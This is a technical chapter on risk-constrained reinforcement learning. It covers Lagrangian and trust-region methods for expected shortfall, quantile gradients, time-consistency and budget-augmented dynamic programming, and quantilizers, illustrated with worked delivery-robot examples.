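Tangri and Calliess (2026) note in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* that Lagrangian methods do not bound violations during training. Those violations harm nobody in a simulation, such as the one Chow and colleagues used to test their method. Their simulated buyer must purchase within 20 periods. In each period the buyer either accepts the current price or waits, and after a wait the price doubles with probability 65% and otherwise halves. They set N to 500,000 and the limit to 3 at ε = 5%, and they measured performance on 10,000 further runs after the parameters had converged.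 A designer who trains a physical robot in a real market also bears the losses from every episode before convergence.

### When the multiplier never settles

A larger step size would make the robot react faster but also make the multiplier swing more widely. Once the robot has switched to the long route, its expected shortfall is 3 and the multiplier falls by 27d per batch until λ is below 0.014 again and the robot returns to the market. If it always takes the route with the lower penalised loss, it keeps switching between the routes, and each batch has an expected shortfall of either 46 or 3. The multiplier rises by 16d per batch on the short route and falls by 27d per batch on the long one. These changes must balance in the long run, so the robot uses the short route in 27/43 of the batches, about 63%.

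The average of the batches' expected shortfalls is then exactly 30, but the expected shortfall of all trips together is 30.9, slightly above the limit. This is because the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression can use a different threshold for each kind of batch when computed separately, but must use a single threshold for the pooled trips. A mixture of policies therefore has an expected shortfall at least as high as the weighted average of the individual policies' expected shortfalls.

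Swings like these often accompany a duality gap, which is the difference between the best reward possible under the constraint and the Lagrangian's value at the best multiplier. Take the original market with a limit of 20, and suppose that the robot can't randomise. Its best permitted policy is the long route, with a mean loss of 3. The best multiplier is 0.064, at which the Lagrangian for both routes, written as a loss, is 3 + 0.064 × (3 − 20) = 1.912. The gap is therefore about 1.09. If the robot can randomise, taking the short route 68% of the time gives an expected shortfall of exactly 20 and a mean loss of 1.912, which closes the gap.

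Randomising doesn't always close the gap. With ε = 2% and a limit of 28, the best permitted randomised policy takes the short route 40% of the time, but no multiplier λ makes that share a local optimum. A slightly larger share has a lower penalised loss whenever λ is below 0.036, and a slightly smaller share does whenever λ is above 0.026. Chow and colleagues' proof ends at a saddle point, where no small change to the policy and threshold, or to the multiplier, is an improvement. This problem has no such point. One solution is to hold t fixed. At t = 3, the constraint becomes a limit on an ordinary mean, which is linear in the coin's bias, and the largest permitted share is also 40%. A designer can solve the problem for several fixed values of t and keep the best policy.

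### Learning quantiles of the loss

The threshold t is an estimate of a quantile. The quantile at level u is the loss that a share u of outcomes doesn't exceed, so the value at risk at tail fraction ε is the quantile at level 1 − ε. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, estimate quantiles with the quantile-regression loss, which penalises guesses that are too low and too high at different rates. For a guess y and an observed loss L, the penalty is

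u × (L − y) if L is above y, and (1 − u) × (y − L) otherwise.

At u = 98%, the penalty for guessing too low is 49 times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount. On the short route, the average penalty is 1.37 for a guess of 0, 1.07 for a guess of 10 and 1.97 for a guess of 100. The best guess is 10, the value at risk at ε = 2%. In general, raising the guess y slightly reduces the penalty by u per unit for every loss above y and increases it by 1 − u per unit for every loss below y. The two effects balance when a share u of the losses lies below y.

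A learner can apply this rule after every observation, raising y by u times the step size if the loss was above y and lowering it by (1 − u) times the step size if the loss was below y. The threshold update of Chow and colleagues is the same rule with u = 1 − ε and each change in y multiplied by λ/ε.

Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the whole loss distribution rather than one quantile. The designer trains a neural network to predict evenly spaced quantiles of the remaining loss from each state. After each step, the training target is the loss from that step plus a randomly chosen quantile from the network's prediction for the next state. Every step therefore supplies training data, including those in episodes that end well.

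The expected shortfall is then the average of the predicted quantiles in the worst fraction ε. This estimate can be very inaccurate if there are too few quantiles. With 20 quantiles at levels 2.5%, 7.5% and so on up to 97.5%, only the last lies in the worst 5%. On the short route that quantile is 10, so even a perfectly trained network would give an expected shortfall of 10 instead of 28. With 100 quantiles, five lie in the worst 5%. Four are 10 and one is 100, so their average is 28.

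*Tail-Safe Hedging* (Zhang, 2025), a preprint, trains an agent that trades to offset the risks of a portfolio of options. Its network takes the quantile level as an input, so it can predict a quantile at any level instead of only those on a fixed grid. Zhang estimates the expected shortfall by drawing levels at random and averaging the predictions that fall in the tail. With uniform draws and ε = 5%, only one draw in twenty falls there. Zhang therefore draws level u of the return with a density proportional to e^(−u/T), which favours the worst returns, and corrects for this by weighting each draw by the inverse of its density. At a temperature T of 1, 7.7% of draws land in the worst 5%, and at T = 0.5, 11% do. A feedback controller adjusts T to keep this share near a target, such as 1.5ε. Zhang's formula for the exact expected shortfall mistakenly integrates over the lowest losses, which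 are the best outcomes, but the sampled version correctly uses the lowest returns.

However finely it divides the tail, such a network, like the bootstrap, can't account for catastrophes that are absent from its data.

### Constraining a quantile directly

A designer can also limit the value at risk itself by requiring that P(L > c) ≤ ε, which engineers call a chance constraint. Chow and colleagues train under this constraint with a simpler version of their algorithm that doesn't require a threshold. It changes the multiplier by d times the difference between the share of episodes whose loss exceeds c and the permitted share, ε.

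Like value at risk, a chance constraint does not respond to injuries that are rarer than its limit. When the robot's injury rate doubles from 1% to 2%, a constraint that permits 5% leaves the multiplier at 0, so the robot keeps taking the short route.

Such a constraint also provides less training signal as the agent becomes safer. If 0.2% of episodes exceed the limit, a batch of 1,000 episodes contains about two that do, and the risk term in the policy's update depends only on those two.

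### Episodes that tail gradients ignore

The gradient of expected shortfall has a milder form of the same problem, because only the worst fraction ε of each batch contributes to it. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes two consequences for agents that minimise expected shortfall itself. Training wastes most of its data, since only 20 episodes in a batch of 400 contribute to the gradient when ε = 5%. Worse, the agent may never learn from its successes, which Greenberg and colleagues call blindness to success.

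Their example is a maze with a goal worth 16 points, where each step costs one point, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, with probability 20%, a guard charges an exponentially distributed payment with a mean of 32 points. Crossing the zone costs 6.4 points on average, but the average over the worst 5% of crossings is about 76, so an agent trained to limit tail losses should take the longer path. Early in training, however, up to 90% of episodes reach neither the goal nor the guard, and these all have the same low return. The worst 5% then consists of identical failures. The gradient weights each failure by the difference between its loss and the value at risk. That difference is 0, so the gradient vanishes. If an episode does find the long path, its loss is too small to be in the tail, and the update ignores it.

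Greenberg and colleagues bound the chance of escape. Suppose that a share B of a policy's outcomes, with B larger than ε, are tied for worst. The gradient stays at zero unless a batch happens to contain so few of these failures that better episodes enter its worst fraction ε. The probability that this ever happens in n rounds of N episodes is at most

n × exp(−2N(B − ε)²).

With B = 25%, ε = 5% and a million rounds, the bound is about 1 in 80 million for N = 400 and 11% for N = 200. For N = 100 it exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. Small batches escape more easily because their tails are noisier.

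Training under a limit is less prone to this problem than minimising expected shortfall. In the Lagrangian, the gradient of J uses every episode, so the agent can still learn to reach the goal. But the risk term is estimated from no more data than before, and this term dominates the update when λ is large.

To prevent blindness, Greenberg and colleagues begin training with a tail fraction of 100%, which is the ordinary mean, and gradually lower it to ε. To waste less data, they also sample difficult conditions more often and weight the episodes to correct for this. If the simulator places a guard in half the episodes instead of 20%, each episode with a guard gets a weight of 0.4 and each one without gets a weight of 1.6. They prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the gradient to at most ε times its former value, or a twentieth at ε = 5%. In their driving test,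 an agent trained on the mean had an accident, an agent trained with the standard tail gradient stayed needlessly far behind the car in front, and their agent kept a safe margin. The sampling method requires control over the environment. A designer can add guards to a simulated maze but can't easily increase the number of careless pedestrians in a real market.

### Quantile gradients

Luo and Delage look for a remedy that doesn't require such control. Expected shortfall is an average of the quantiles in the tail, so improving those quantiles improves it. Unlike expected shortfall, a quantile allows an update that scores every step. Their policy update is a weighted sum of the standard tail gradient and a quantile gradient. Both gradients are meant to improve expected shortfall, so the weights don't change the objective.

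To compute the quantile gradient, the algorithm picks a random level within the tail at the start of each episode and looks up the total loss that the network predicts at that level. It then tracks the loss so far. If the predicted total is 10 and the first step incurs a loss of 3, the algorithm next uses the level at which the network predicts a remaining loss of 7 in the new state. It makes an action more probable if the action's outcome tends to be better than the prediction at the current level, so successful episodes also affect the policy.

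Luo and Delage compared the methods in three simulated tasks with batches of only 20 episodes, repeating each experiment with 10 random seeds. In a maze, one square on the shortest path added random noise with a standard deviation of 30, so a detour was better under the tail objective at ε = 10%. The combined method quickly settled on the detour, while the standard tail gradient, which could use only two episodes per batch, failed to learn a reasonable policy. In a spacecraft landing task, the right half of the ground added noise to the reward. Only the combined method came close to landing on the left every time, and it had the best expected shortfall at ε = 20%. In the third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the standard gradient did learn to avoid the noisy region, but slowly.

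Return capping, a competing method from 2025 by Mead and colleagues, also uses every episode. It caps returns at the value at risk, so an agent gains nothing from making good episodes better. Agents trained this way reached high returns in the maze but did not choose the detour with every seed. The method also requires the value at risk of the best policy, which the experimenters happened to know for the maze.

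There is still little evidence for quantile gradients. Luo and Delage don't know whether the quantile updates converge from an arbitrary start, and they designed their tasks to make cautious behaviour easy to recognise. They also minimised tail risk without imposing a limit on it. To use their method with a limit, a designer would put the combined gradient in the risk term of the Lagrangian, but the multiplier would be as slow as before.

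### Trust regions

A multiplier corrects a policy after it has caused losses, whereas trust-region methods try to prevent bad updates by keeping each new policy close to the one that generated the data. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the mean logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the two policies' actions. When the divergence is small enough, data from the old policy predict the new policy's losses fairly well.

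Zhang gives an inequality of this kind for expected shortfall. If the KL divergence is at most κ in every state, then

new ES ≤ old ES + predicted change + C√κ + smaller terms.

The constant C depends on the episode's length and on the size and smoothness of the losses. To halve C√κ, the designer must divide κ by four. The inequality compares each policy with its predecessor rather than with the limit c, so over 100 updates the permitted errors can add up to 100 × C√κ.

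The robot shows how small κ may have to be. Suppose that it starts to drive faster and its injury rate on the short route rises from 1% to 2%. The KL divergence of the new loss distribution from the old one is

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.94 × ln(0.94/0.95) = 0.0039.

So a change that raises expected shortfall from 28 to 46 can have a divergence of 0.004 over a whole 50-step episode, an average of less than 0.0001 per step.

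Zhang adds a filter that checks every trade before the agent makes it. The filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest allowed trade to the one proposed, under fixed rules such as a maximum trade size and a cap on borrowing. If an allowed trade exists and the filter's model of the market is accurate to within a known error, the portfolio stays within the rules. In tests, all on simulated markets, the complete method improved the worst 1% to 3% of outcomes compared with the filter alone. Removing either the controller for the quantile levels or the penalty on KL divergence made expected shortfall worse. Zhang reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

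### The Cantelli constraint

Tangri and Calliess combine a trust region with a different estimate of tail risk. Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability of a large loss using only the mean μ and standard deviation σ. Setting that bound to at most ε, for a limit c above the mean, gives the constraint

μ + σ × √(1/ε − 1) ≤ c.

They use the constraint to limit value at risk, but it also applies to expected shortfall because, as they point out, it is equivalent to a limit on the largest expected shortfall that any distribution with the same mean and variance can have. On the short route at ε = 5%, the left-hand side is 1.4 + 10.1 × 4.36 = 45.4, while the true expected shortfall is 28. A limit of 30 would therefore rule out the short route even in the original market.

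The Cantelli constraint is cautious, but its estimate can use more of the data. Tangri and Calliess compare how many episodes in a batch of N contribute to the estimate for each kind of constraint. This effective sample size is pN for a chance constraint, where p is the probability of exceeding the limit. It is εN for expected shortfall, where ε is the fraction of worst episodes being averaged, and fN for the Cantelli constraint, where f is the probability that an episode has any cost at all. The relative variance of each estimate is roughly inversely proportional to its effective sample size. If every episode has some cost, N is 1,000, ε is 2% and p is 0.2%, the effective sample size is 2 for the chance constraint, 20 for expected shortfall and 1,000 for the Cantelli constraint.

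The advantage depends on costs being frequent and not varying too much in size. The robot has a loss on only 5% of its short trips, so at ε = 5% expected shortfall and the Cantelli constraint both have an effective sample size of 50 in 1,000. The Cantelli estimate is less reliable than even that sample size suggests, because injuries account for 100 of the mean squared loss of 104. In a batch with 4% damaged parcels and no injury, the left-hand side of the constraint would be 8.9 instead of 45.4.

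To fit the constraint into step-by-step training, the algorithm has to split the squared total loss into one term per step. It keeps a running total y of the earlier losses and assigns each new loss x the term x² + 2yx. For losses of 3 and then 4, the terms are 9 and 16 + 24 = 40, which add up to 49, the square of 7. Each update then searches the trust region for the policy with the highest reward that meets the constraint. If no policy there meets it, the update lowers the estimated risk as far as it can.

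If losses k steps ahead are weighted by γ^k, a theorem guarantees that such an update leaves the mean loss at most √(2δ) × γ/(1 − γ)² × A above the limit. Here δ is the size of the trust region, and A is the largest change in expected loss that the new policy's choice causes in any one state. With δ = 0.01, the factor in front of A is about 13 for γ = 0.9 and 1,400 for γ = 0.99. Tangri and Calliess set γ to 1 in their experiments. The theorem gives no finite bound for that value, so only measurements support the method there.

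The experiments used three simulated environments, with 30 random seeds each, and allowed at most 2% of episodes to exceed a cost limit. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery; in PointGoal, a robot steers around hazards to a target; and in IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy squares. The table gives averages over the second half of training.

| Environment | Method | Episodes over the limit | Seeds within 2% | Reward |
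|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Cantelli, trust region | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | ES, trust region | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | ES, Lagrangian | 4.8% | 3% | 48 |
| | No constraint | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| PointGoal | Cantelli, trust region | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | ES, trust region | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | ES, Lagrangian | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| | No constraint | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| IcyLake | Cantelli, trust region | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
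| | ES, trust region | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
| | ES, Lagrangian | 35.4% | 0% | 1.0 |
| | No constraint | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

An agent whose expected shortfall at ε = 2% is within the limit can exceed that limit in at most 2% of episodes. The Lagrangian method averaged 4.5% or more, so it broke its own constraint late in training. In IcyLake it did no better than an unconstrained agent. The trust-region version was much closer to the target, though it still broke its constraint in EcoAnt. The Cantelli method was the safest by this measure, but in EcoAnt and PointGoal it earned only about 6% of the unconstrained agent's reward.

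Its success in those two environments was also partly luck with the shape of the distribution. Every seed in both ended up violating the Cantelli constraint, and the agents stayed within 2% only because the inequality overestimates the risk of most distributions. Assuming a normal distribution would have badly underestimated the risk. With the mean and standard deviation that the agents reached in EcoAnt, that assumption predicts that about one episode in a billion exceeds the limit, but the actual rate was two million times higher. Because the agents didn't meet the Cantelli constraint, it gives no guarantee about their expected shortfall.

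## The limit over a sequence of decisions

A limit on expected shortfall applies to the total loss of an episode, but an agent makes its decisions one at a time, and many agents replan after each observation. This causes no problem for an ordinary mean. A plan's mean loss is the average of its mean losses in the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, so an action that lowers the mean in one state also lowers the overall mean. Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process, relies on this to work backwards from the last step and find the best action in each state separately. Expected shortfall cannot be split up this way, because a state's share of the worst fraction ε depends on what can happen in all the other states.

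### A plan that changes on arrival

Suppose an agent minimises expected shortfall at ε = 50% and breaks ties by mean loss. A fair coin sends it either to state A, where it loses 10, or to state B, where it can accept a sure loss of 4 or take an even gamble between losing 0 and losing 6. Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes is the half that leads to A, so the expected shortfall is 10 whatever the agent would do in B. Gambling gives a lower overall mean loss, 6.5 rather than 7, so the agent plans to gamble. Once it is in B, the gamble has an expected shortfall of 6, because the worst half of its outcomes is the loss of 6, while the sure loss has an expected shortfall of 4. An agent that recalculates in B therefore takes the sure loss and departs from the plan certified at the start.

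In this case the switch only raises the mean. If state A costs 0 instead of 10, the switch also raises the expected shortfall:

| Action in B | Expected shortfall at the start | Expected shortfall on arrival in B |
|---|---|---|
| Sure loss of 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Gamble between 0 and 6 | 3 | 6 |

With the gamble, the worst half of all episodes is now the 25% that lose 6 and another 25% that lose nothing. Under a limit of 3.5, only the gamble passes at the start. An agent that switches on arrival has an expected shortfall of 4 over whole episodes, so it breaks the limit by switching to the action that looked safer. The delivery robot, by contrast, broke its limit by taking more risk when it tossed its coin again.

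A risk measure is time-consistent if, whenever one plan is no riskier than another in every possible next state, it is also no riskier now. Expected shortfall is not time-consistent. In state A the choice makes no difference, so the sure loss and the gamble are equally risky, and in state B the sure loss is less risky. Measured at the start, however, the sure loss is riskier.

One remedy is to forbid the agent to replan, but it would then need instructions for every possible history of states and actions, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. A practical remedy needs a short summary of the history that still contains enough information for the agent to choose its next action.

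### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that an agent can minimise the expected shortfall of its total loss L by tracking one number in addition to the current state. They start from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, in which expected shortfall is the minimum over t of t + E[(L − t)+]/ε. For a fixed t, the agent only has to minimise the mean of the overshoot (L − t)+, which dynamic programming can do. The overshoot depends on losses from earlier steps, so the agent tracks them with a budget z, which starts at t and falls by the loss of each step. A policy that chooses actions from only the current state and budget can be optimal among all policies, including those that use the full history. The designer solves the problem for each t and keeps the t that gives the lowest value of the formula.

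In the second version of the example, the best threshold is t = 0, so the agent arrives in B with a budget of 0. The mean overshoot from there is 3 for the gamble and 4 for the sure loss, so the agent gambles. In the first version, the best threshold is t = 6. Neither action in B can then exceed the budget, and the agent again gambles because the gamble has the lower mean loss. Recalculating on arrival reproduces the original plan in both versions, but only because t stays fixed. An agent that chooses a new t in B minimises the expected shortfall of the remaining loss alone, and it takes the sure loss as before. A certificate for the agent therefore has to cover the starting threshold and the rule for updating the budget as well as the table of actions.

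Tracking the budget also lets the agent take different actions in the same state. Set ε = 25%, and suppose that the agent loses either 10 or nothing on the coin and then always reaches B. If it takes the sure loss at B whatever the coin's result, its expected shortfall is 14 and its mean loss is 9. If it always gambles there, its expected shortfall is 16 and its mean loss is 8. With t = 14, it reaches B with a budget of 4 if it lost 10 on the coin, and 14 if it lost nothing. A budget of 4 covers the sure loss but not the gamble's possible loss of 6, so the agent takes the sure loss. A budget of 14 covers either loss, so it gambles. Its expected shortfall is then 14 and its mean loss is 8.5, a combination that no deterministic policy that depends only on the state can match.

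To impose a limit c, the designer fixes t and requires the mean overshoot to be at most ε(c − t). In the example, with t = 0 and a limit of 3.5, this cap is 0.5 × 3.5 = 1.75. Over whole episodes, the plan to gamble has a mean overshoot of 1.5, which is within the cap, while the plan to take the sure loss has a mean overshoot of 2, which exceeds it. Lagrangian training can enforce the cap, with the budget as an extra input to the policy.

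### Nested risk measures

A designer can instead make plans consistent by changing the measure. A nested risk measure applies expected shortfall at every step, to the loss of that step plus the risk calculated for the next state. In the version where A has a loss of 0, the nested risk of B is 4 with the sure loss and 6 with the gamble. The agent compares these same two numbers at the start and at B, so it plans to take the sure loss and does so when it arrives. Nested measures are time-consistent by construction, and dynamic programming works on them without adding anything to the state.

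The resulting number, however, is not the expected shortfall of the total. The gamble's nested risk is 6, twice its expected shortfall of 3, because the calculation takes the worst half of the worst half. The difference grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps independently adds a loss of 1 with probability 50%, the nested risk at ε = 50% is 10, while the expected shortfall of the total is about 6.2. A total of 10 occurs on average once in 1,024 episodes. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, note that nested measures often lead to excessive caution and give policies that are harder to interpret.

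A nested measure can also be too low. Suppose the agent goes to one state with probability 25% and loses 100 there for certain. Otherwise it goes to a second state, where it loses 100 with probability one third and nothing with probability two thirds. Half of all episodes lose 100, so the expected shortfall at ε = 50% is 100. The nested calculation gives the second state a risk of 66.7 and averages it with the first state's 100, which gives 83.3. This policy would therefore pass a nested limit of 90. So a designer who cares about the total loss can't rely on a nested limit even as a cautious substitute.

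### Dividing the tail fraction among states

A table that lists every budget can become very large, because the running loss has no natural upper limit. Several researchers therefore tried carrying a tail fraction, which always lies between 0 and 1, as the extra number instead of a budget.

Their starting point is the dual form of expected shortfall, in which an opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/ε. Let the opponent first multiply the probability p(s) of each next state by a factor m(s). Inside that state it can still multiply probabilities by 1/(ε × m(s)), which is the cap for a tail fraction of ε × m(s). This gives

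ES at ε = max over m of the sum of p(s) × m(s) × (ES in state s at tail fraction ε × m(s)),

where each factor is between 0 and 1/ε and their average, weighted by p(s), is 1. In the example where A costs 0, the opponent can double the probability of B. The tail fraction in B becomes 100%, the gamble's expected shortfall there is its mean of 3, and the formula gives the correct total of 3.

Pflug and Pichler proved this decomposition for a fixed policy. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar, Mannor and Pavone, 2015) used it to search for the best policy, with an algorithm that finds the best action for each combination of state and current tail fraction. Other researchers built on the algorithm for years, including in work on motion planning for automated vehicles. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and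 colleagues, 2023) showed that the algorithm can return the wrong value and the wrong policy however finely it divides the tail fractions.

The error comes from the order of the choices. The agent actually commits to a policy before the opponent picks the worst factors for it, but the algorithm has the opponent choose first and the agent respond, which makes the agent look better than it is. Hau and colleagues' smallest example uses returns, so larger numbers are better and the measure at ε = 50% is the average of the worst half of outcomes. Two states are equally likely. In the first, a safe action returns 0 and a risky one returns 100 with probability 60% and −50 with probability 40%. The second state returns 10. The worst half averages 0 with the safe action and −14 with the risky one, so the best achievable value is 0.

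Let w be the probability that the opponent gives to the first state. The safe action is then worth 10 − 10w, and the risky one is worth the larger of 10 − 60w and 90w − 50. If the agent has committed to the safe action, the opponent sets w = 1 and the value is 0. If the agent can respond to w, the risky action is worth 40 at w = 1, so the opponent does better with w = 0.6, its best choice, where both actions are worth 4. The algorithm therefore returns 4, although no policy can achieve it.

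In a second example, the error leads to a bad decision. The first of two equally likely states now offers three actions, and the second returns 200. At ε = 50%, the algorithm reports a value of 100 and selects either of two actions whose true value is 0. The third action has a true value of 50 and is the only optimal action for starting tail fractions between 37.5% and 68.75%, but the algorithm does not select it at any starting tail fraction. The loss from choosing wrongly has no upper bound because it grows with the largest reward of one of the bad actions.

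*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) traces how the figure of 100 arises. One of the two bad actions returns 0 for certain, and the algorithm's policy takes it when the tail fraction in the first state is 50% or less. Above 50%, the policy takes the other action, a gamble with a large top reward. To find the true worst half, the opponent would have to double the probability of the first state. That would raise the tail fraction there to 100%, where the policy takes the gamble, and the calculation would then use the gamble's high mean. So the opponent leaves the state probabilities unchanged, the tail fraction on arrival is 50%, and the calculated value is the average of 0 and 200. But the real agent always reaches the first state with a tail fraction of 50% and takes the 0, so the figure of 100 depends on a gamble that the agent never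 makes.

Godbout and Durand also proved that, for any policy that depends on the tail fraction, this calculation never gives a value below the true one for returns, or above the true expected shortfall for losses. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is. A designer who requires the worst half of returns to average at least 40 would see 100 and approve a policy whose true value is 0, even though the third action would have met the requirement. The designer can catch this by measuring the finished policy on whole episodes instead of relying on the value in the table. The decomposition correctly evaluates any policy that depends only on the state and not on the tail fraction.

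Value at risk doesn't have this problem. Hau and colleagues proved that a similar decomposition finds the best policy for value at risk. It works because the policy and the division of the tail fraction are both chosen to maximise the return, and the order of two maximisations doesn't matter.

### One policy for every starting tail fraction

Part of the appeal of the 2015 algorithm was that a single run seemed to produce a policy for every starting tail fraction. A designer could then tighten ε without training again. Godbout and Durand proved that in general no such policy exists, whatever algorithm searches for it. They used the example with three actions and worked out which action is best at each starting tail fraction, and with what tail fraction the agent then reaches the first state:

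| Starting tail fraction | Factor on the first state | Tail fraction on arrival | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2 | 50% | Certain return of 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | Third action |
| 75% | 2/3 | 50% | Gamble |

In all three cases, the agent arrives in the same state with the same tail fraction but needs a different action. A deterministic policy based only on the state and tail fraction can therefore be right in at most one case. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting tail fraction. They leave open whether a policy of this kind with a correct value always exists for a single given starting tail fraction.

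A budget avoids the conflict. Given a state and a remaining budget, the best action is the one with the smallest mean overshoot, regardless of ε. The designer needs ε only to choose t at the start, so a table of the best actions for every state and budget works for every tail fraction. Godbout and Durand describe the 2011 method as limited to one starting level, but that limit applies only if the calculation is done for a single starting threshold instead of all budgets at once.

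### Charging the overshoot step by step

Muni and colleagues built such a calculation after identifying two weaknesses in Bäuerle and Ott's version. First, the agent receives no feedback until the episode ends, when it learns its total overshoot, so it receives none in a process that never ends. Second, the 2011 version uses a Bellman operator, the rule that dynamic programming applies repeatedly to improve its estimate of each state's value, that adds no cost at any step. The operator only passes on the values of later states, so if every estimate starts at zero, they all stay there. Muni and colleagues prove that zero is the only bounded solution. The operator has the right properties only on a narrow class of unbounded functions, and it is unclear how to keep a neural network within that class.

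Their remedy is to charge the agent at each step for the increase in its overshoot. If the budget is z and the step costs x, the charge is

(x − z)+ − (−z)+.

Suppose that the budget is 10 and the losses are 4, 8 and 3. The remaining budget falls from 10 to 6, then to −2, then to −5. The old scheme applies a single penalty of 5 at the end. The new one applies penalties of 0, 2 and 3 after the three steps, which also add up to 5. Once the budget is overspent, each further unit of loss adds one unit of penalty, and if a later step brings a gain of 1, the agent gets 1 back.

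For processes without an end, Muni and colleagues weight a loss k steps ahead by γ^k, where γ is a number below 1, and divide the budget by γ after each step to keep it in proportion. With V(s, z) as the smallest expected sum of future charges, their operator replaces each estimate of V(s, z) by the

minimum over actions of { charge + γ × mean of V(next state, (z − x)/γ) }.

The smallest achievable expected shortfall is then the minimum over t of t + (V(start, t) + (−t)+)/ε. The charges add up to the final overshoot minus any overshoot at the start, so adding back the starting overshoot, (−t)+, gives the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula again.

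The total charge, whether positive or negative, can never exceed the total size of the losses. If no loss or gain at a single step exceeds x_max, V therefore stays between −x_max/(1 − γ) and x_max/(1 − γ), whereas the value in the old scheme grows without bound as the budget becomes more negative. Muni and colleagues prove that, from any bounded starting estimate, each application of the new operator multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and that the correct V is the only bounded solution. At γ = 0.95, at most 0.6% of the initial error remains after a hundred applications. They also prove that V is constant for budgets beyond x_max/(1 − γ) in either direction, so the table needs only a bounded range of budgets, which removes the main advantage of using tail fractions.

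The table still has to round budgets to a grid. If losses are never negative and the grid has spacing Δ, always rounding the budget down gives

lowest possible ES ≤ ES of the resulting policy ≤ reported ES ≤ lowest possible ES + γΔ / ((1 − γ)ε).

Unlike the 2015 algorithm's figure, the reported figure is at or above the true expected shortfall of the policy that the agent will follow, so any error overstates the risk. However, an accurate figure can require a large grid. At γ = 0.95 and ε = 5%, the last term is 380Δ. To guarantee an error of at most 1 when the loss at each step can be as high as 10, the grid needs about 152,000 budgets for every state.

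This guarantee depends on knowing the transition probabilities. For cases where they are unknown, Muni and colleagues adapt Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. The agent can use one observed transition to update its estimates for every budget, because it can calculate what the next budget would have been from any current one. The estimates converge with probability 1 to the correct values for the rounded problem if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. After a finite amount of training, the reported figure is an estimate rather than a proven upper bound.

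Muni and colleagues tested both methods on a small simulated terrain. The robot's loss is 1 for each step and 10 for entering a crater, and it sometimes moves in a direction it did not choose. They used 5,000 budgets and 10 random seeds. A single run produced policies for tail fractions from 1% to 100%, and they simulated 10,000 episodes with each policy. At small tail fractions, the robot took a longer route, entered fewer craters and had a better expected shortfall than a robot trained on the mean. Q-learning closely matched the calculation with known probabilities except at tail fractions of 50% to 60%, where the best route changes. They have not yet tested the method with neural networks, which most agents in larger environments would need.

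The discount γ also affects what the certificate covers. At γ = 0.95, an injury with a loss of 100 counts as 7.7 if it happens 50 steps into the episode, so a policy can meet a limit on discounted losses and exceed the same limit on undiscounted ones. For episodes of a known maximum length, the designer can set γ to 1 and work backwards from the last step. The charges still add up to the overshoot of the undiscounted total, and the calculation finishes after a fixed number of steps, so it doesn't rely on the error shrinking.

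## Quantilizers and other limits on departure from trusted behaviour

All the methods so far need a separate estimate of each new policy's tail losses. A designer can instead limit how far the agent may depart from a reference policy, a trusted policy whose losses people have observed and accepted. This also gives some protection against harms that the agent's objective omits, as long as the reference policy rarely causes them.

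Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed such a rule in 2015 and called an agent that follows it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents the rule as a formal version of satisficing, which means settling for a good option instead of searching for the best one.

### Sampling from the best trusted actions

A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by estimated utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from it at random. The fraction is a share of the reference policy's probability, not of the number of actions, so a common action takes up more of it than a rare one. At q = 100% the quantilizer copies the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 its choice narrows to the action with the highest estimated utility among those the reference policy ever takes.

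Suppose that the delivery robot replaces a human courier who had four ways of crossing the town, and that the designer scores them mainly by speed. A quantilizer with q = 25% would choose as follows:

| Way across town | Estimated utility | Courier | Quantilizer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the railway line | 9 | 5% | 20% | 4 |
| Through the market at a run | 5 | 15% | 60% | 4 |
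| Through the market at a walk | 3 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |
| Long route | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0 |

The first two options account for 20 of the 25 percentage points, and the other 5 come from walking through the market. Dividing each share by 25% gives the quantilizer's probabilities. An agent that maximised estimated utility would always cross the railway line, 20 times as often as the courier did.

No likelihood ratio can exceed 1/q. The ratio is exactly 1/q for actions above the cut-off and 0 for actions below it. The action at the cut-off and those above it have a combined reference probability of at least q, so filling the fraction q takes at most all of the cut-off action's probability. Its ratio is therefore also at most 1/q.

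Now suppose that each action a has a hidden cost C(a), which the utility estimate omits and which is never negative. Let D(a) be the action's probability under the reference policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Since Q(a) is at most D(a)/q,

sum of Q(a) × C(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of D(a) × C(a).

The quantilizer's mean hidden cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the reference policy, or 10 times when q = 10% and 100 times when q = 1%. If crossing the railway line has a hidden cost of 10 and the other options have none, the mean hidden cost is 0.5 for the courier, 2 for the quantilizer and 10 for the maximiser.

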